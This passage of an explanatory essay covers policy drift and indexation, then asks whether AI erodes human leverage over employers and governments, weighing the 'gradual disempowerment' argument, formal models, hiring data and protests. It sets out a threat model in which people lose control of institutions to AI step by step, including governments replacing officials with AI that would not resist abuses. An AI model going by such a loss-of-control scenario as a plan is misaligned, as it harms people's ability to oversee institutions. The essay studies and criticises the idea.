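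A simple example shows why both sides might agree to this. One group with the power to block bills wants a rule's effect to be 3, and another wants 7. They compromise on 5, but circumstances will push the effect to either 3 or 7, with equal probability, and the group that likes the result will block any correction. If each group's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants, a fixed law costs each of them an average of

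(0² + 4²) / 2 = 8

If an agency always keeps the effect at 5.5, the first group's loss is 2.5², or 6.25, and the second group's is 1.5², or 2.25. Both groups are better off with the agency, and both would accept any agency that aimed for a value between about 4.2 and 5.8.

This bargain depends on nobody knowing which way the rule will drift. Inflation predictably shrinks a fixed benefit, so those who want a smaller benefit do better by refusing to delegate. Delegation is easier to agree on in areas like drug safety, where new products could make an old rule either too strict or too lax.

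An agency may also fail to use its power. Congress lets the Labor Department set the salary below which employers must pay most white-collar workers overtime, and the department left the figure unchanged from 1975 to 2004. In 2024 it tried to raise the threshold and schedule updates every three years, but a federal court in Texas ruled that the department had exceeded its authority.

### Courts and electoral districts

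Where legislators gain from outdated districts, as in postwar Japan, courts can force an update. Tennessee's constitution required new legislative districts every ten years, but its legislature had not drawn any since 1901. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the US Supreme Court allowed voters to challenge such districts, and in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) it required both houses of every state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population. In Alabama, about a quarter of the population had been able to elect a majority in either house. Almost every state redrew its districts within a few years. If a legislature does not update its districts after the national census, held every ten years, a court can now do so.

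The judges based this remedy on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but they have not found a similar right to a benefit of a particular value. In 1967 Congress ordered states to adjust their estimates of poor families' needs to reflect higher living costs. The Supreme Court enforced the order in *Rosado v. Wyman* (1970), but it allowed states to pay only a fraction of the updated amount, so they could comply without paying more.

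### How indexation can fail

Lawmakers can weaken indexation through changes few people notice. In 1983, Congress moved the annual Social Security increase from June to December. A six-month delay to a 3.5% increase costs a retiree 1.75% of a year's benefits. In 2017, as part of a much larger tax law, Congress tied federal tax brackets to a slower-growing price index. If the new index rises by a quarter of a percentage point less each year, the thresholds will be about 5% lower after 20 years than they would have been. Governments can also interfere with the statistics. Weaver notes widespread accusations that Argentina's statistical agency suppressed inflation figures, partly to hold down payments on indexed bonds.

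An index can also measure the wrong thing. Social Security follows the prices paid by urban wage earners and clerical workers, according to Fox Business' *The Story Behind the Craziest Social Security COLA Increase in History*, although most recipients are retired and tend to spend more on health care. The original 1972 formula counted inflation twice for people who had not yet retired, and Congress corrected it in 1977. Santa Fe, New Mexico, will tie its minimum wage to housing costs as well as consumer prices, The Spokesman-Review (2025) reported.

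Even an accurate index does not make up for earlier losses, as with the British earnings link. Missouri and Alaska already had indexed minimum wages when their voters approved further increases in 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute.

### The democratic objection

Critics argue that automatic rules let past legislatures decide how today's taxpayers spend their money. Voters in 2026 might prefer to spend more on schools or social care than on pensions, but indexed programmes get their increase before anyone debates the alternatives. Rickman (2026) reports in *Is the state pension triple lock on borrowed time?* that the Office for Budget Responsibility expects state pension spending to grow from 5% of the economy to around 9% by 2075–76, though much of that growth comes from an ageing population. Automatic rules can also help politicians escape responsibility, which, according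 to Weaver, is why they adopt them.

The best reply is that a fixed amount is automatic too. A legislature that sets a benefit at 100 a month with no index has in effect scheduled a cut every year, at whatever rate prices rise, and later voters did not choose that either. An index can still be repealed, and a government that wants a smaller benefit has to propose one openly. This happened with the triple lock. *Burnham to change pension triple lock from 2030 to fund National Care* (Self, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the change at Labour's conference in September 2026, after a union leader had warned that scrapping the policy would be "electoral suicide". The change takes effect after the next general election, so voters will have a chance to reject it.

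This is a convincing defence of indexes that maintain a benefit, but it does not justify the triple lock's ratchet, which raised pensions relative to both prices and earnings without anyone deciding how high they should go. The defence is also weaker in the United States, where a minority can block the repeal of an index just as it can block an increase in the minimum wage.

All these devices require someone who can measure what a rule originally did and someone with the authority to restore it. In 1976 Japan's Supreme Court found that the imbalance between electoral districts in the 1972 election was unconstitutional, but it let the result stand. In 2019 the US Supreme Court declined to police districts drawn for partisan advantage because it found no workable standard for how much was too much. Lawmakers can compare a cash benefit with a price index, but they have no similar index for the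 bargaining power that the Wagner Act once gave workers.

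## Does AI weaken human leverage by the same mechanism?

Human leverage is the influence people have over employers and governments that depend on their work, taxes, service or consent. AI could weaken it in partly the same way that inflation weakens a fixed benefit, because a right can stay in law while new technology makes it less useful. The comparison is only partial because a legislature created the benefit and can raise it, while most human leverage was never enacted.

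*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their leverage step by step until they no longer steer their own societies. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" is relative to the usual scenarios of sudden AI takeover. The process could still be very fast by the standards of welfare policy.

### The argument in steps

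Kulveit and colleagues think that large institutions serve people's interests reasonably well today, and they explain why this might not last.

1. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Both therefore have a reason to look after people, in addition to the pressure they face from voters and consumers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
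3. Organisations that adopt the substitutes outcompete those that don't, so even reluctant ones follow.
4. Institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but these controls no longer have dependence behind them.
5. A loss in one area leads to losses in others. For example, people who earn less can pay for fewer campaigns and newspapers, which makes it harder to win laws that would protect their incomes.

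None of this requires an AI system to seek power or deceive anyone.

The fourth step needs the most explanation, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. An election removes a government only if officials, police and soldiers act on the result. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that American soldiers and civil servants have a duty to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have strong reasons to resist abuses. A president who could replace them with AI systems might not face the same resistance.

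The best historical evidence for the first step comes from countries that depend on oil or minerals. In The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and many such governments neglect schools and health care. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on far more governments, because income from AI companies could replace income from workers.

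However, oil states differ a great deal. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Neither government relied much on its citizens' taxes, so the need for revenue cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare when they fear for their survival.

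Norway is an even clearer exception. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, but it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found any. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

The oil states therefore support a weaker version of the argument, that a government that doesn't need people's money may neglect them if nothing else restrains it. The claim that formal controls would fail even in established democracies is conjecture, because no modern state has stopped needing its people while continuing to hold elections. Even Norway needs workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

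### What the later models assume

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tried to put part of the argument into equations. Sahoo imagines governments after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In this scenario, AI systems that compete for attention make visible crises seem more urgent than slow dangers, so governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies. As governments lose expertise, they hand more decisions to AI, which reduces their expertise further. Meanwhile, the AI systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them years earlier.

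Sahoo writes that prevention agencies wither without explicit cuts, and that votes and budgets continue while the real decisions move elsewhere. This closely resembles policy drift, although Sahoo doesn't cite Hacker.

The central equation concerns human capacity C, which is an institution's ability to challenge and change what an AI system recommends:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. U is 1 in a year when people do not use their capacity and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the yearly loss from full delegation (δ) at 8% and the yearly loss from disuse (α) at 9%. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year, so an institution whose capacity starts at 100 has about 16 left after ten years.

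The equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can stay level if people delegate nothing and keep practising, but it can never rise. Sahoo reports that capacity falls past a point of no return after 8 to 50 years under every set of rates tested, and presents this as a sign that the result is robust. But any positive rates would make capacity decline for as long as people kept delegating. If an institution rebuilt 5 units of capacity each year, the decline would stop at about 29 units, where the yearly loss equals the gain (5/0.17). Sahoo also says that redesigning government would let capacity recover, which this equation doesn't allow.

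The paper's historical test is weak too. Sahoo calculates that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in 2020 prices, and that its share of all federal spending fell from 86% to 52%. The shares cannot be right, because the federal government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is at most about 6% of that. Even correct figures would show only that prevention lost money, not that AI contributed. The model illustrates how delegation and lost expertise could reinforce each other, but it assumes the loss is irreversible.

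*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a more careful model of a much smaller problem, one person who relies on an AI adviser. It measures the person's loss as the difference between what they could have achieved alone at the start and what they can expect to achieve after taking advice for some time, judged by their original goals. In the model, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less through their own choices, even if their goals stay the same. This result depends on an assumption about how the adviser's influence works, and the model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes the person's goals. It also doesn't cover whether a government would stop serving people who rely on AI.

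Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in how people use chatbots, and suggested how individual reliance might become a problem for society. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If people in these teams defer to AI in ways that don't reflect their own values, and the teams still outperform everyone else, a growing share of important work will depart from what people want. Researchers can check real conversations for this kind of deference, but the rest is a prediction. Sharma and colleagues describe the disempowerment in Kulveit's argument as more permanent and structural than the kind they studied.

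Gradual disempowerment also has no agreed measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for research to define it formally, even for the armed forces alone, and warns that people may not notice it until they have already given up authority.

### Three protections that could drift

No author appears to have applied Hacker's concept of drift directly to the loss of human leverage, though some writers on AI use the same word. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) takes the terms "drift" and "conversion" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, and uses "drift" to mean making a series of small choices without noticing that they add up to a life-changing commitment. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reports that automated welfare systems in New York and Michigan drifted from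 supporting claimants towards controlling them, while systems in California and Washington did not. That would be policy drift only if the rules and officials' interpretation of them had stayed the same.

We can test the comparison by asking whether AI would weaken some protections without any change to their text, and whether lawmakers could restore them.

**The right to strike.** Suppose a company produces output worth 1 million a day, and a strike halts 90% of it, costing the company 900,000 a day. The company then hands much of the work to AI systems, so a strike halts only 30% and costs 300,000 a day. The workers' right to strike hasn't changed. But if their demands would cost the company 9 million, a strike now takes 30 days to cost it that much instead of 10, and the strikers have to go without pay for three times as long.

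Workers do not all lose the same amount of leverage. If the company has cut its staff from 3,000 to 1,000, a strike still costs it 300 a day for each striker. The remaining workers may be in about as strong a position as they were, while the 2,000 who lost their jobs have no work to withhold. A few technicians could even gain leverage if the AI systems can't run without them, because a walkout by those technicians could stop all production. Automation therefore weakens a strike only if the company can keep running without the remaining workers.

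This fits the definition of drift, but an update to the law would be hard to write. Canada has banned many employers from using replacement workers during a strike, and lawmakers could extend such a ban to software brought in to do the strikers' jobs. But that would not help if the company had automated the work years earlier. For a strike to cost the company as much as it once did, lawmakers would have to make the company depend on people again.

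Many countries fund social insurance, such as pensions and unemployment benefit, through a contribution on wages. The law can keep the contribution rate the same while wages become a smaller share of the economy. The table shows an invented country with a 20% rate and stable prices.

| | Before AI | Partial automation | Near-complete automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
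| Share paid as wages | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Total wages | 600 | 750 | 300 |
| Contributions | 120 | 150 | 60 |
| Contributions as share of output | 12% | 10% | 2% |

With partial automation, the fund takes in more money than before, although wages are a smaller share of output. This could well happen. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in 12 industrialised economies, a technological change that reduced labour's share of income would raise wages. That estimate assumes competitive markets, so it may not hold if labour's share falls because a few companies gain market power.

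With near-complete automation, the fund's income halves although the country is three times as rich. Coverage may shrink as well, because people who never find a job don't build up a record of contributions. Both losses are drift in Hacker's sense. Lawmakers can correct them by taxing profits or sales instead of wages and giving people benefits whether or not they have worked. The country could afford these changes, but lawmakers might not vote for them.

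European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Suppose a law requires an official to review every benefit claim that an AI system rejects. An official who receives 42 rejections in a seven-hour day can spend ten minutes on each. If the system handles more claims and sends 840 rejections a day, the official has 30 seconds for each. A person still reviews every rejection, as the law requires, but has too little time to find out whether the system made a mistake.

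Sahoo warns that a formal right to challenge a decision can even encourage governments to delegate more, because the procedure makes the system look accountable. The paper offers no evidence that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the procedure's existence as proof of protection. The share of decisions that officials overturn isn't sufficient proof either, since a low share could mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking. An inspector could learn more by inserting known errors and counting how many the officials catch.

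The duty to review is the closest of these protections to ordinary drift. Its purpose is fairly clear, and rising caseloads weaken it much as inflation weakens a fixed benefit. Lawmakers could update it by limiting how many cases each official handles. The right to strike fits least well, because it gets most of its force from the employer's need for workers, which the law never guaranteed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

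A disability benefit of 100 gives a baseline for measuring what recipients have lost. Human leverage often has no such baseline, because no legislature decided that a strike should halt 90% of output or that a government should need its citizens' taxes. Hacker's claim about family leave has the same problem, since it was unclear whether the welfare state had ever promised the missing protection. Lawmakers who wanted to preserve leverage would therefore often have to create something new, which would be layering rather than updating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes one such arrangement, meant to give people leverage like that of workers who can refuse to work.

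Competition also plays a larger part here than in most cases of drift. If one company cuts its costs by replacing workers, its rivals may have to do the same, even if every manager would prefer to keep the staff. Like drift, this can happen without anyone intending it. The more important difference is that competition can also discourage the remedy. Drago and Laine argue that a country which taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind countries that did not. A country that raises its disability benefit to keep up with inflation faces no such disadvantage. No one knows how strong this pressure would be, and governments could reduce it by agreeing on common taxes.

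The loss may also weaken people's ability to demand a remedy. A pensioner whose pension loses a quarter of its value still has the same vote, and more reason to use it. Workers whose employer no longer needs them have lost the leverage they would have used to press for compensation. Similarly, the decline of American unions made it harder to update the labour law that had contributed to that decline. But unions could still appeal to state legislatures and voters, who had not lost power at the same time. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose influence over employers, politicians and culture together, leaving them fewer ways to seek a remedy.

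The last difference is that AI may weaken human leverage faster than inflation erodes a benefit, and the loss may be harder to reverse. When inflation is low, a fixed benefit takes decades to lose half its value, and a legislature can restore it with one vote. A company could replace half its staff much faster than that. To reverse the change, a government would have to persuade or force the company to give up a cheaper way of working, and the company would need people who still knew how to do the job. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured the speed or reversibility of the loss for human leverage as a whole.

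Even a fast loss of leverage need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between transferring authority to AI, eroding people's real influence, and losing any realistic way to restore it. Each step needs its own evidence. A government that lets AI decide benefit claims has taken the first step, but it may still have officials who can overrule the system, other systems it could switch to, and a legislature that can change the rules. Anyone claiming that the loss was permanent would have to explain why all of these had failed.

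Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises Kulveit's argument for including only feedback that makes things worse, as when lost income leads to lost political influence, and hardly allowing for losses that provoke organised opposition. The argument also treats countries as more alike than they are. The European Union, with its stronger job protection and social insurance, may absorb the shock better than the United States. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent and worldwide has to explain why it would happen under such different institutions.

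### Could people keep influence without being needed?

The opposing case is that people can keep their influence through ownership, votes and law, even if nobody needs their work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half and give the money to people. The notes also question why the heads of governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control, since there are few of them, they would have AI advisers to warn them, and they could make agreements with one another.

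This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is less reassuring for most people. The same notes acknowledge that only a small fraction of people own significant capital, and that power could become extremely concentrated among owners, executives and officials. They guess that everyone losing power, despite AI systems that do what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a disaster caused by AI with the wrong goals. A worker without savings would lose leverage whether everyone lost power or a few people kept it.

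Ownership also depends on law. A shareholder has a claim on a company's profits because courts and police enforce it, and a tax on AI income helps people only if a government collects it and pays it out. So the economic case depends on the political one, which is that voters could still make a government act for them even if it no longer needed them.

Retired people provide some evidence that humans could keep political leverage even if AI replaced their labour. Borretti points out in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that older people in Western countries hold great political power without having jobs. British pensioners got the triple lock and American retirees got automatic benefit increases, while inflation eroded payments to poor American mothers. Many of these mothers were also outside the workforce, but retirees had stronger organisations and far more votes. This suggests that a group's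 political strength depends on more than whether the economy needs its labour.

Retirees are an imperfect precedent, though. Most of them worked for decades, and many voters think they have earned their pensions. Younger workers also expect to grow old, so they have their own reason to protect the system. People who had never been able to find work might get less sympathy. More importantly, retirees have influence in countries where governments still need most adults to work, pay taxes and staff the state. Borretti suggests that retirees' power lasts because "the people with the jobs and the guns" don't want chaos. If so, it depends on other people's leverage.

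Norway supports the opposing case more strongly, because its institutions have kept a huge source of income under democratic control for decades. It also suggests that timing matters, since those institutions were in place before the money arrived. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the outcome they fear. They doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people in autocracies, where AI surveillance and armed drones could make rebellion hopeless. Their view is also conjecture. The central disagreement is that Kulveit and colleagues think elections and laws work partly because governments depend on people, while their critics think they can keep working without that dependence.

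The critics also argue that a gradual loss leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them solve it. The history of drift gives less reason for confidence. Congress has known for decades that the minimum wage and the asset limits for disabled people lose value every year, and it could correct them just by changing a few numbers. Even when there is time to act, the people who could stop a gradual loss may have little reason to.

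## Would people notice and resist a loss of leverage to AI?

People who lose their jobs know what they have lost and who took it away. A company can avoid creating such a clear grievance by waiting for staff to leave and replacing only some of them. Suppose it employs 100 junior analysts, a quarter of whom leave each year, and hires 25 new ones each year to replace them. It then buys AI systems that do part of the work, and hires only 20 a year. After three years it has about 88 analysts, and eventually it will have 80, without dismissing anyone.

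Each year five people miss out on a job they would once have got. None of them can tell that this has happened, because the company turned down many other applicants too. They have no announcement to protest against and no former colleagues to organise with. If the experiments on acts and omissions are a guide, the public would also blame the company less for not hiring people than for dismissing them.

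### Jobs that employers never offer

American payroll records suggest that something like this is happening to young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by language models.

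Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

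The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, by at least as much in the most exposed. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in even the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the totals alone would hardly have shown a problem.

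Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation looks weak, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked and hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for each occupation's exposure to interest rates. Education is harder to rule out. Before adjustment, young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Graduates' jobs may have been in trouble for other reasons, or AI may be affecting those jobs in particular because language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that degrees teach.

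The ADP figures also show a larger gap than national surveys do, and some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. Still, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

French data show that hiring can fall sharply while the number of jobs barely changes. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (October 2026), compared occupations whose tasks AI can easily perform or assist with to those where it can do less. The researchers combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs between January 2019 and March 2026 with a survey of firms' use of AI (Le Monde Informatique, *IA générative*). A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation, taking into account the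 need for expertise, physical presence and human contact. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations (Journal du Net, *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, 2026).

| Change since November 2022, ages 21 to 29 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hires on permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

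Suppose 100 young people used to join an exposed occupation each year and 100 left. Now 72 join and 77 leave. The occupation shrinks by only five people a year, but 28 fewer young people join. This fits the finding by Bergeaud and colleagues that total employment did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively and other firms. The exposed occupations hired about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts, though some of that drop probably reflects the general slowdown in hiring.

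The fall in departures may be a sign of lost leverage. Employees can bargain by threatening to quit, but that threat weakens when other employers stop hiring. Neither study shows this directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the adjustment in employment rather than in base pay, whereas a serious loss of bargaining power should eventually hold pay down. Pay may lag, though, because employers are slow to cut wages. So far, the evidence shows that fewer young people are getting into these jobs, but not that those already in them have lost bargaining power.

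In November 2026, Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was behind a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), found that employment had generally grown since November 2022 regardless of exposure to AI. It grew more slowly among people aged 15 to 29 than among those aged 30 to 49 (Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*). But Mehdi and Frenette could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States.

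Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* calls layoffs caused by AI "largely non-existent" in Canada, but a quiet loss by definition involves few layoffs. The finding that hiring fell regardless of exposure to AI is evidence against such a loss, because AI should have reduced hiring most where it can do most of the work. Differences in method may partly explain why the American result differs. The Canadian age group, 15 to 29, includes many students with part-time jobs, while the American ADP sample covers only full-time workers and its gap is concentrated among those aged 22 to 25.

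### Can people notice a loss that economists dispute?

The best argument that people would lose leverage to AI without noticing is that the cause is hard to identify. Researchers with millions of payroll records can't agree on whether AI reduced hiring, so a graduate with fifty unanswered applications has no way of knowing whether AI is the reason. Employers can blame interest rates, and they may well be right.

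Economists, however, are measuring this loss as it happens. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) promise to update the main results of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* every month. The French estimate of 75,000 lost hires made headlines within days, whereas campaigners against a frozen benefit have to work out the loss and then persuade newspapers to print it. Employers are also open about their expectations. In a Banque de France survey from early 2026, described by Genre and Parpais, some 7,000 firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

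But counting jobs would not capture every loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer through investments or government payments while they make a shrinking share of economic decisions. The economy would seem to be thriving, and someone whose income rose every year would have no obvious moment to notice a loss. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many struggle to afford the basics. People would certainly notice that, but by then they might have too little leverage to do much about it.

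Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to spend part of their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, which would make the loss of leverage harder to stop even if people noticed it. This is plausible, but companies have long lobbied against labour laws, and legislatures have still passed some.

### The case for open conflict

Jedlička thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers, when people actually respond to what they believe is happening. Their response can have large effects even if the belief is false. When enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, Jedlička suggests, whom the public blames for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused them.

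This weakens the argument from uncertainty. If anger depends on blame rather than proof, people can get angry before economists settle the question. Students who believe that AI has closed off their careers may protest even in a country where it hasn't, and people who have lost jobs to AI may blame immigrants or a bad economy instead.

People mobilise around an interpretation when they share a grievance, have an organisation and see a political opening. Jedlička also expects counter-mobilisation, because employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who earn their living from the industry would have reason to defend it. The conflict would therefore set groups of people against each other. It could begin before AI has caused much harm, because people act on what they expect. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity,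 a hypothetical threshold in AI development.

Jedlička expects stronger resistance than in the past, partly because many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. The hiring data make this less convincing. Experienced professionals have lost little so far, and employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10% among American workers aged 35 to 49. The losses have fallen on people at the start of their careers, who often have no union and no workplace.

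### The machine-breakers

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers began destroying threshing machines in 1830. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The British government made breaking textile machinery punishable by death in 1812 and sent thousands of troops to the affected counties. After the Swing Riots, the authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

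The Luddites' revolt was short-lived, but the farm labourers of the Swing Riots achieved more. In their study of the riots, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the labourers the most successful machine-breakers of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Even a revolt that fails at the time can frighten or persuade people with power. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before Parliament widened the right to vote.

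Both groups had a visible target, a machine that stood in a known workshop or barn and belonged to a named employer. The hand-loom weavers' experience is closer to a slow loss. Their earnings fell for decades as their numbers grew and power looms spread, and they spent much of that time petitioning Parliament for a minimum wage, which it refused. They noticed the decline and resisted it, but they had no single event to rally the country around.

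AI might also make governments better at containing protest. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to coordinate. The British government in 1812 depended on soldiers willing to face their own countrymen, but a government with automated policing would not. No democracy has tested this prediction against a mass movement, but if it is right, people would do better to protest early.

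### What has set off resistance so far

Resistance to AI in 2025 and 2026 has come mostly from organised groups, and the clearest successes followed a specific, dated event. American video game performers were on strike from July 2024 to June 2025, mainly over AI. Their new contract requires studios to get a performer's consent before using a digital replica of their voice or likeness, and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike. Without the right to suspend consent, a studio could keep producing new material with the replicas during a strike, which would weaken the performers' leverage.

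The union could strike without waiting for a mass layoff because its old contract had expired, so it could bargain over losses its members mostly still feared. Film and television writers had done the same in 2023, when they won limits on AI after a strike of nearly five months. Their contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many series, which is one of the few ways to protect jobs that employers might otherwise never offer. But these contracts cover only union members in industries that still need them, and most young people looking for office work have no contract whose expiry would give them a chance to bargain.

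Announced layoffs give workers a date and someone to blame. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The union took the case to the country's workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing. In August the bank admitted that it still needed the staff, withdrew the cuts and apologised. The fall in French hiring affected far more people but produced nothing comparable. The bank's reversal is weak evidence of what protest can achieve, though, because the AI system had failed to replace the workers.

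School districts have gone further than most employers in restricting AI. In September 2026, New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all of its students, as Education Week reported. These bans changed the rules at once in the country's two largest districts, but they concern how children learn, so they are weak evidence of whether people would defend their influence over employers. School districts also face less competitive pressure than companies.

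Other protests have concerned future losses. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to demand a halt to the race for more powerful AI, and ended their strikes without getting one. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories objected to a process rather than to any one event. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, though not necessarily because of the letter, and Congress has not passed a law to slow development.

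The signatories are unusual because their employers still need them. An AI company that ignored a thousand of its own staff would risk losing people it could not easily replace. As AI takes over more of their work, the same letter would put less pressure on their employers.

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The complaint cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and it relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. Opponents of policy drift often go to court too, but this case is too recent to have changed much.

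These last cases fit Jedlička's expectation that people would act before the harm arrived. But the people who have acted on a loss that is still distant are mainly activists and insiders who follow AI closely, and Jedlička agrees that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread.

### Worry without a grievance

Many more people are worried about AI's effect on jobs than have protested about it. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. In the United States, the Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In February 2025, it had reported that only 32% of workers expected AI to lead to fewer opportunities for themselves in the long run. Pew worded the two questions differently and put them to different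 groups, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest many people see a danger to workers in general and not to themselves.

When a minimum wage is frozen, much of the public may not know that it is losing value, which protects the freeze from opposition. The problem is different with AI, because most people seem to know that it could take jobs but lack a personal loss that they can trace to a decision. A poll in which two-thirds of people say they are worried is therefore weak evidence of how many would join a strike or change their vote.

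Successful resistance by people who have jobs could also make the remaining loss harder to notice. If unions and courts make it expensive to dismiss staff, a company has more reason to shrink by not hiring. Current employees would keep their jobs, and the loss would fall on people who had not yet applied. France, where permanent contracts are well protected, fits this pattern. But American employers can dismiss most workers easily, and the gap there also came from hiring, so protection against dismissal can't be the whole explanation.

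### How to tell which view is right

Occasional strikes and lawsuits fit either view, because even people who expect a quiet loss of leverage expect some protest. Better evidence would come from who protests, when, and with what result.

| Question | Supports a quiet loss | Supports open conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Where do people protest? | At employers that announce layoffs | Also where employers have only slowed their hiring |
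| Who takes part? | Employees defending jobs they have | Graduates and others whom nobody has hired |
| When does protest grow? | After a sudden, visible loss | While losses are still small or disputed |
| What does it achieve? | Terms for a shrinking group of members | Laws or contracts that also protect outsiders |

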